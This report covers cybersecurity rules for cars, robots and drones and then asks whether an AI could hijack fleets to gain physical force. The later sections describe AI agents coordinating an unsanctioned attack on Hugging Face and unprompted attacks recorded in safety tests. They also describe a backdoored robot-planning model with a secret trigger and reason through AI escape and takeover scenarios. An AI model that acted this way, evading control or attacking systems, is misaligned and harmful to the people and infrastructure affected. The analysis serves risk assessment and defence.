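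After approval, the maker has to keep monitoring vehicles on the road and report to the authority at least once a year. It must deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. If the authority finds the reports or repairs inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate, and the maker may then lose its approvals. Losing them is a strong penalty, but the authority relies mostly on what the maker tells it. The system will probably work better against carelessness about known threats than against weaknesses the company hasn't thought of.

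UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to protect software updates from tampering, restore the old function if an update fails, and tell users about each update, according to slides by the Italian company Intecs Solutions (2021). The Jeep would have struggled to pass, since one of its chips accepted new software without checking who had written it. But makers can tell an owner about an update without asking permission, so an operator like Ruter would still need its own way to refuse one.

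Neither regulation prescribes the engineering in detail. For the details, many makers use ISO/SAE 21434, which covers how to watch for reports of flaws, judge whether they matter for a particular vehicle, and divide the work between carmaker and suppliers. Hegyi and Erdődi (2025), in *Connected and Exposed*, class it as voluntary, though suppliers increasingly adopt it because their customers expect it.

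China has its own compulsory standards, GB 44495 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 for software updates. Both took effect on 1 January 2026, according to SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity*. The UN rules influenced them, but SESEC warns European makers to expect technical differences. Makers have until 1 January 2028 to bring existing vehicle types into line with the update standard (Finite State).

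### Vehicles and gadgets that the car rules miss

In the EU, R155 has applied to new types of cars, trucks and buses since July 2022 and to all new ones since July 2024. Great Britain began applying it to new types on 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Cars from before these dates can stay on the road unchanged. A newly built car may also belong to an older type. If the maker could not have developed that type under the new procedures, the maker only has to show that it gave security adequate thought.

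R155 becomes compulsory in the EU for new types of motorcycle in December 2027 and for existing types in June 2029, according to Medam (2026), in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*. Trailers can be approved under R155, but Medam finds no date by which they must be. Tractors fall under the update rule but not under R155, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. However, John Deere's reported lockout in Ukraine suggests that a tractor can be as easy to stop remotely as a car.

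It is also unclear who checks on a maker once it stops producing a model, though most of a car's life comes after that point. Under R155, makers are expected to keep monitoring, but one document before the UN working party includes the question of which authority oversees such duties (GlobalAutoRegs).

The rules also leave a gap for gadgets that owners add to their cars. Medam describes the case of the MiCODUS MV720, a GPS tracker that could cut off a car's fuel by remote command and had a built-in master password. Researchers began trying to reach its maker in September 2021, and a year later the company had reportedly fixed its website and apps. Carmakers must now look out for such flaws, but the tracker's maker has no duty to tell them about any.

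Medam sorted 75 products that had published flaws or had featured in hacking contests, including chargers, trackers, dashcams and cars. Twenty-six could affect a vehicle but had no formal link to any vehicle maker. Only three fell outside both R155 and the EU's law on connected products. That number rises to 25 if a UN rule on electrical parts makes dashcams and similar gadgets official vehicle components, which the legal texts leave unclear. The sample can't show how common such products are on the market, and Medam's readings of the law are one engineer's interpretation. They do show how a dashcam that can reach a car's wiring might end up covered by no security rule.

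### What Europe asks of robot makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network (McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*). It excludes cars, but robot mowers, vacuum cleaners and humanoids seem to fit the definition. The Act also covers any remote server that a product needs for one of its functions, which would include the kind of server that gave Makris access to Yarbo's whole fleet.

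Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report a flaw that attackers are using, or a severe security incident, within 24 hours of learning of it. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This duty covers products already on the market, even those the maker no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

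The deadlines would probably not have made Yarbo act faster. They start only when a maker has reliable evidence that a malicious person is using the flaw, or learns of a severe incident. Medam notes that a research finding doesn't count, and CISA knew of no real attacks, so Yarbo could have kept reassuring Makris without missing a deadline.

A later part of the Act fits his case better. From 11 December 2027, makers must repair flaws, disclose the ones they have fixed and give the public an address for reporting new ones. But these duties apply only to units sold from that date, or substantially modified after it. A mower bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2035, and the Act would not require its maker to fix it.

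### The American ban on Chinese and Russian car software

The United States has taken almost the opposite course. Its road safety regulator offers carmakers only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines, but in January 2025 the Commerce Department finalised a ban aimed at the second worry. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that adversaries with access to these systems could collect sensitive data and "remotely manipulate cars on American roads".

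The rule covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives an automated car. The software ban starts with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New import ban on connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian components*. Companies must declare each year that they comply.

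Since 17 March 2026, carmakers have needed Commerce Department authorisation to sell new cars in the United States if the relevant systems contain software that Chinese or Russian entities designed, developed, made or supplied (DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026)). Polestar, an electric car brand owned by the Chinese group Geely, will have to leave the American market from model year 2027. Volvo, also owned by Geely, has not had to leave. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) takes this as a sign that regulators consider how a brand manages its software as well as who owns it. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

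The Commerce Department's original proposal included trucks and buses, but the final rule covers only passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), because the department considered the supply chain for commercial vehicles too complex (Trucking Dive). The department promised a separate rule "in the near future" but doesn't appear to have issued one. The ban therefore leaves out buses like those Ruter tested.

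Congress is considering going further. Proposed legislation would limit Chinese ownership, which could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). A Senate defence bill would keep vehicles that break the Commerce rule off military bases after 1 July 2027, and a wider group from 2029 (Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*). The Senate proposed a similar measure the year before, but the final law left it out.

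A planned Chinese safety standard will require new vehicles with driver assistance to support continuous monitoring and remote management, according to Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. This may help a maker notice a fault or an attack sooner, but it will also give every such car a remote management channel that an intruder might use.

### The FCC and foreign-made drones

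The American restriction on drones is broader and covers every foreign country, with some exceptions. On 22 December 2025 the FCC, the communications regulator, put new models of foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List, which in effect bans their import and sale (Wilson Sonsini's *FCC Restricts Authorization of Foreign-Made Drones and Critical Components* (2026)). One exception, which lasts until the end of 2026, covers drones that the Pentagon has vetted (Morgan Lewis' *FCC exempts certain drones and components from Covered List* (2026)). Owners may keep flying the drones they already have.

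In January 2026, DJI asked the FCC to reconsider its ban, and on 20 February it sued in a federal appeals court. It argues that the FCC exceeded the powers Congress gave it and denied the company due process (Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting*). The FCC wants the court to dismiss the case as premature, because its staff made the decision and the commissioners haven't yet reviewed it. The commissioners have no set deadline for that review (*FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*), so DJI could wait a long time for a ruling while the ban stays in force. A court decision on 14 August in DJI's separate dispute with the Pentagon did not change the FCC's restrictions (DroneLife (2026)).

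| Machine | European security rule | American ban on foreign technology |
|---|---|---|
| New car | R155, for all new cars since July 2024 | Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, connectivity hardware from 2030 |
| New heavy truck or bus | R155, as for cars | None under the 2025 rule |
| Tractor | Outside R155 | None under the 2025 rule |
| Consumer drone | Probably the Cyber Resilience Act | New foreign models since December 2025 |
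| Robot mower or humanoid | Probably the Cyber Resilience Act | Neither ban is aimed at them |

### Are the bans worth their cost?

The best argument for a ban is that security certification cannot prevent a carmaker from misusing its own access. R155 lists abuse by a company's own staff as a threat, but the company designs the protection and holds the keys. A government that wanted to stop cars in another country would probably save that access for a crisis, so the lack of known attacks so far is weak evidence of safety.

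DJI responds that the government never gave it a chance to address any concerns, and DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026) argues that the government had a year to prove a threat and didn't. The earlier reply, that someone may be holding access in reserve, is somewhat persuasive here too, but it could justify banning any foreign product. A better answer is that a regulator can test for access even when nobody has misused it, as Ruter did. A rule that treats a drone from an allied country like one from China also doesn't seem to be based on a specific threat.

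The US ban on Chinese software in connected cars is hard to comply with. Jacobs reports in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul* that suppliers often refuse to show carmakers their source code, and that makers can't easily replace software written for one particular system. The Commerce Department softened the deadline by allowing Chinese code to remain if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it before 17 March 2026. An American firm, Eagle Wireless, acquired code from Quectel, a Chinese maker of the modules that connect cars to phone networks.

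This exception makes sense only for the second worry. If a Chinese company no longer owns or updates the code, Beijing has less power to misuse it. But any flaws in the code remain after the sale, and the programmers who wrote it probably still know where the weak spots are.

Domestic products also have flaws, as critics point out. Chrysler, Tesla and KARR Security all supplied American drivers with systems that outsiders broke into, and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, exposed the locations of about 800,000 electric cars in 2024, as Hegyi and Erdődi recount. These flaws justify adding security rules to the bans, but not dropping the bans, because a car can have such flaws and also come from a maker whose government might turn hostile.

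The case for restrictions seems good for road vehicles whose makers can change how they drive or whether they start. That includes heavy vehicles, so exempting them is hard to defend except as a delay. The case seems weaker for small consumer drones if the concern is physical force, because they weigh about a kilogram and somebody has to launch them. Governments may still have reason to worry about their cameras.

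### An attacker with no government behind it

Bans on foreign software do little to stop criminal groups or lone hackers. These attackers don't have a carmaker's legitimate access to its cars and can't order a carmaker to use it, so they have to break in, and they will choose a badly protected server whatever country it is in. In the Manhattan traffic model, the cars most likely to split the city came from the four largest makers in New York State. Removing Chinese software from those cars would still leave each maker with a fleet server that can reach its cars.

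Bans may help indirectly, because a carmaker that has traced all its software through its suppliers will know which models to patch when somebody finds a flaw. They may also do harm, because code that suppliers rush to write could have more mistakes than the code it replaces. DroneDJ (2026) also notes that the drone ban keeps newer, safer models off the American market while old ones keep flying.

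Security rules are more useful against hijacking than bans on foreign software. If a car rejects unsigned updates and its maker guards the server against misused passwords, an intruder needs more skill and time. But the rules apply mainly to new vehicles, and an attacker can look for older ones.

### Do makers find or fix flaws faster now?

No published measurement shows that these rules and bans have an effect. Medam found no case that had triggered the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting deadline, though the reporting duty had begun only a few weeks earlier. R155 has been in force longer, but manufacturers report to the authorities, not the public, so outsiders can't compare repair times before and after it took effect.

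Repair times in known cases show no clear trend. Tesla and DJI each fixed their servers within days, in cases nine years apart, while the KARR patch took longer than the Jeep patch had a decade earlier. Repair time seems to depend less on the year than on whether the maker could fix the flaw on a server and whether it took the researcher seriously.

The European reports could eventually answer the question, since makers have to file one when they learn of an attack and another after a fix is available. The EU would only need to publish the time between the two, without naming products. Those figures would cover only flaws that attackers already use, so they would leave out many of the cases in which researchers took over cars and robots.

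## Could an AI do the hijacking, and would it gain the force it lacks?

An AI could probably do much of the work of hijacking machines, but it would gain far less physical force than one would expect from the number of machines. Human hijackers have been slow because they had to study each model separately and steer each machine by hand. Miller and Valasek spent a year learning how two cars' computers behaved, and Makris drove one mower at a time. AI may ease both limits, but however well it hacks, most of the machines within its reach are in the wrong place and have no hands.

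### What AI systems have done in cyber tests

The British government's AI Security Institute tests how long a hacking task an AI can finish on its own, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the tasks leading models could finish four times out of five had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. However, six tasks is a small sample, and the institute had timed few people on them.

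The AI Security Institute also builds practice networks, called ranges, in which an AI has to carry out a whole attack. One range imitates a company's office network and has 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview finished the office range in three of ten attempts but failed Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the ordinary computers in that range, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the same model finished the office range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

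These ranges are easier than real networks. The institute gave the model initial network access, included no active defenders, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. The institute says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. But the results may understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving at the largest computing budget the institute allowed.

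An intruder has already used AI against an organisation that runs physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026 someone broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026) describes the intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area. The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but while exploring the office network Claude found a server that connected that network to the control systems and identified its importance. Claude then tried a long list of passwords, and none worked. Dragos found no sign that the intruder got any further.

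Dragos concluded that the AI introduced no new industrial techniques but cut days or weeks of work to hours. It also says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure without human direction. Dragos sells industrial security, so it has little reason to play down the danger.

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents (copies of AI models that work through a task by themselves) attacked a real company, Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI was running hacking tests on tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 then took part in the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their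 own tasks to gain information for the group.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can organise a large operation without a person in charge. The three investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to read the records with AI tools that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture. The agents were apparently trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark their test, which is very different from trying to control anything physical.

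The AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests, including attacks on real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knows of no real-world harm from them.

### Machines are harder to practise on

No AI moved a vehicle or a robot in any of these cases. An attacker can copy software, attack the copy and start again after a mistake. Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten attempts at Cooling Tower and lost nothing. But when Valasek and Miller replaced the software on the Jeep's second chip, a mistake would have wrecked the unit, and one of their steering tests ended in a ditch. An AI with no machines of its own would have to learn from simulations, which may be wrong, or from strangers' vehicles, whose owners might notice.

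The cyber tests are more relevant to fleet servers. Finding the ownership mistakes at Yarbo and DJI took only ordinary skill with apps and networks, and Azdoufal found DJI's with the help of an AI coding assistant. AI hackers will therefore probably affect fleets before single cars like the Jeep, where controlling the steering took separate study after the break-in.

### Can an AI drive a robot?

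In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Only one team of four could use Claude. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the dog and its sensors. There were plenty of instructions online, but some were wrong, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early and needed a hint from the organisers.

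Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. At one point the team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the dog and switched it off.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a follow-up ten months later in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the work alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

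| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both human teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Wrote a program that fetched the ball with nobody steering | No | No | No |

Opus 4.7 could steer the robot dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller could, because they watched where the ball rolled and adjusted the next push. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could learn to do this with more time and supporting software, since a colleague with more robotics experience had written a program that worked. The team was testing its employer's product on one kind of robot, with three trials.

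Fetching is hard for the same reason that steering a hijacked machine is hard. The driver has to keep correcting, and the machine moves unsupervised between corrections:

distance between corrections = speed × time between corrections

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI needs one second to look at the camera picture, decide and send a command. In that time, a mower moving at one metre per second travels one metre, which hardly matters on a lawn, while a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. This delay is why AI may soon be good at remotely driving slow robots that balance themselves, but bad at driving fast cars that have no self-driving software.

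The dog's maker also intended its owners to connect computers to it, and the researcher did so by hand. Project Fetch therefore shows what an AI could do with a robot once somebody had given it access. In the cyber tests, AI systems got into networks, but those networks had no robots connected to them. An AI hijacker would have to break in and then control the robot, all over the internet.

An attacker can also hijack a robot through the language model that gives it instructions. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) describes an experiment at Binghamton University in New York State. The researchers altered a language model so that it planned a robot's tasks normally unless a secret word appeared in the request. When someone asked a kitchen robot to cut an apple and included the word, the robot cut a fake hand. On the scale of control, this is a trigger. The attacker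 has to tamper with the model before the robot's maker installs it, then get the word into a request. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers this practical because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one that someone else trained.

The Binghamton team has also built a check called PROTEA, which uses a language model to judge whether each step of a plan serves the robot's goal. It can connect actions that look harmless individually. But a robot maker would have to get the checking model from a source it trusts, because an attacker who tampered with one of a supplier's models could also tamper with a checker from the same supplier.

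### What an AI hijacker could do without, and what it would still need

Human attackers spent the most time studying each model of machine. An AI could read the software of many car or robot models at once, and the Mexican case suggests it can recognise unfamiliar industrial software within hours. It would still need someone to buy a spare computer, open the case or put the car on a lift when it couldn't work out what the machine did from the software alone.

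An AI could also remove the piloting limit by assigning a separate copy of itself to each mower. The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of copies can work towards a common goal. Each copy would need live video and a steady connection to its mower, so the phone network would have to keep working.

AI does not remove the physical limits. A mower driven by a copy of Claude has no more battery than one driven by Makris, and it stops just as quickly when somebody cuts the power with a hardwired button. Claude also can't make the mower open a gate.

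### What the arguments about AI takeover assume

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers how AIs without bodies could defeat humanity. He assumes AI systems with roughly human skills that work together against people, and leaves aside why they would. He estimates that if the first such AI arrived around 2036, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. These copies could earn money, recruit human allies, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs had somewhere to work safe from shutdown. Until then, the AIs would not have enough weapons and robots to fight.

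Hijacking plays only a small part in this account. Karnofsky expects people to hand over many machines willingly, because AI is useful for running cars, robots and perhaps military drones. His AIs also mostly behave well until they can win, so they don't depend on the hours or days a cyberattack might give them. He assumes instead that they can persuade enough people to help, knowingly or not, without anyone noticing in time what the helpers are doing. Karnofsky calls his examples speculative.

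In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes how his team tried to show that no scenario would clearly let an AI cause human extinction. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but not impossible. An AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. If it lacked any one of these, it would fail.

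Vermeer's team considered only extinction, which is much harder to bring about than the takeover of a city, so its doubts offer little reassurance about an AI that seizes some territory. The four requirements are still useful for assessing borrowed force, because a hijacked fleet would give an AI temporary control of some physical systems but no way to maintain them. Karnofsky and Vermeer differ in how worried they are, but both think an AI would need human help along the way.

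In RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or its human users. That total combines mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, but the risk they stress most comes from robots that move easily, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run a very capable AI. Few such robots exist, and researchers use many of them. Vermeer and colleagues think that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and that makers could reduce the risks by applying good security practice.

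One of their recommendations is to favour specialised robots over general ones. This makes sense against hijackers, because someone who takover a robot that can only mow gains little beyond the use of its weight.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players acting as the president's security advisers faced a huge cyberattack and learned a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out. The designers assumed that the agents controlled robots, drones and infrastructure, so the exercise provides no evidence that an AI could gain that control.

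The exercise is more informative about the defenders. Across four runs, players wanted a way to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, including robots, and said the United States had neither a plan nor the means to do so. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. If real officials argued similarly over the culprit, the attacker might be able to use the compromised systems for longer.

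Military equipment matters most when somebody has already put an AI in charge of it. In confirmed cases, outsiders who got into military drone systems have only watched, and an armed drone needs an airfield crew to reload it. An AI that flies drones on a general's orders already has access, crews and ammunition. So does a person who commands the machines and wants to seize power with AI's help. Neither needs to find a flaw in the machines, so protection against hijacking wouldn't stop either of them.

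### How much work could hijacked mowers do?

A rough formula shows how much machine time a hijacker could get from a fleet:

usable machine-hours = machines × share online × share with the flaw × share still held after the response × hours each can work

Yarbo's mowers are a good test because published reports cover two of the five factors. News outlets counted between 6,000 and just over 11,000 mowers, and the flaw affected all of them. The other values in the table are assumptions. The low and middle estimates give each mower one battery charge, and the high estimate assumes each mower spends half of a 24-hour day recharging at its own dock.

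| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 6,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 | Published counts |
| Share online | 30% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| Share with the flaw | 100% | 100% | 100% | All shared one login |
| Share still held after the response | 10% | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| Hours each can work | 1 | 2 | 12 | Assumed |
| **Usable machine-hours** | **180** | **5,500** | **about 107,000** | |

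The range is very wide because the assumptions are multiplied together. The share still held is also an average. Yarbo could disconnect every mower at once, so a 50% share is better understood as an even chance of losing the whole fleet before it has done any work.

Taken at face value, 5,500 machine-hours equals about 690 people working an eight-hour shift. But the mowers stand in gardens on several continents, and an attacker wants force in one place. Suppose a mower can travel at 3 km/h and spends one hour of its two-hour charge on the journey, so that it can come from up to 3 km away. The United States has about one Yarbo for every 2,000 square kilometres:

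average number of mowers in reach = π × 3² ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.014

A place chosen at random has about a one in 70 chance of having a mower close enough, before allowing for mowers that are offline or that Yarbo has recovered.

Mowers do cluster in places. Makris found twelve within 3 km of one site. With the middle assumptions and one working hour left after the journey:

12 × 50% × 100% × 50% × 1 hour = 3 machine-hours

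So a fleet that seems equivalent to several hundred workers would give an attacker just three hours of work at a place they care about, and only if no fence, kerb or neighbour gets in the way.

Robotaxis make a useful contrast. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area. Suppose an intruder took over the server that sends them their destinations, which no outsider has publicly done, and assume that all the cars are online, that half stay under the intruder's control and that each can drive for six hours:

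1,200 × 100% × 100% × 50% × 6 hours = 3,600 machine-hours

That is fewer machine-hours than the mowers provide, but the cars are all in one metropolitan area and can drive themselves to an address. The attacker could therefore bring over a thousand times as many machine-hours to a chosen street as with the mowers, though the cars would yield to traffic and could do little there except obstruct it.

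Neither fleet has hands, so neither can replace a fuse or repair a generator. Increasing the number of mowers from 11,000 to a million wouldn't change that. An AI that could hire an electrician, or deceive one with a plausible work order, would gain more than it would from another fleet of mowers.

AI would change two of the factors. By finding flaws at several makers instead of one, it would add whole fleets to the total. It might also keep control of machines for longer by disrupting the makers' attempts to shut it out, but this disruption could easily backfire because its own commands travel through the makers' servers. Changing a machine's software would not give it more battery or put it closer to the right street.

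### When a few hours might be enough

An AI that needs only one irreversible thing to happen would not have to hold a building for weeks. American troops captured Maduro within minutes of landing, and he remained in custody after the power came back on in Caracas. An AI would have a further advantage, because software can copy itself as fast as the network allows. If stopped cars kept people away from a data centre for an afternoon, an AI running there might spread to computers that nobody was watching and pay people to protect them. The hijacked machines would only have to cause delay, which is what they do best. The AI could also prepare quietly for months and choose when to act.

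This is a serious argument, and it gets around most of the limits on endurance, but the hijacked machines contribute little. An AI that can escape over the network gains most by leaving quietly, and a city full of stalled cars would alert everyone. Engineers could still cut a data centre's power or internet connection from somewhere beyond the blocked streets. The AI would also have to leave the network running for its own escape, so the defenders could use it too. An AI that did get away would still depend on people to keep power stations running and replace broken computers, so it would not meet the last of Vermeer's four requirements.

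In Caracas, too, the lasting result came from trained troops who were already on their way. An AI with such helpers might well use a few hours of confusion, but its force would come mainly from the helpers.

A short window could also be enough if the AI used the machines as a threat, though hijacked machines are badly suited to this. Karnofsky imagines AIs that have built up enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack them. To make such a threat believable with hijacked machines, the AI would have to demonstrate its control, and the owners would then know which fleet to disconnect.
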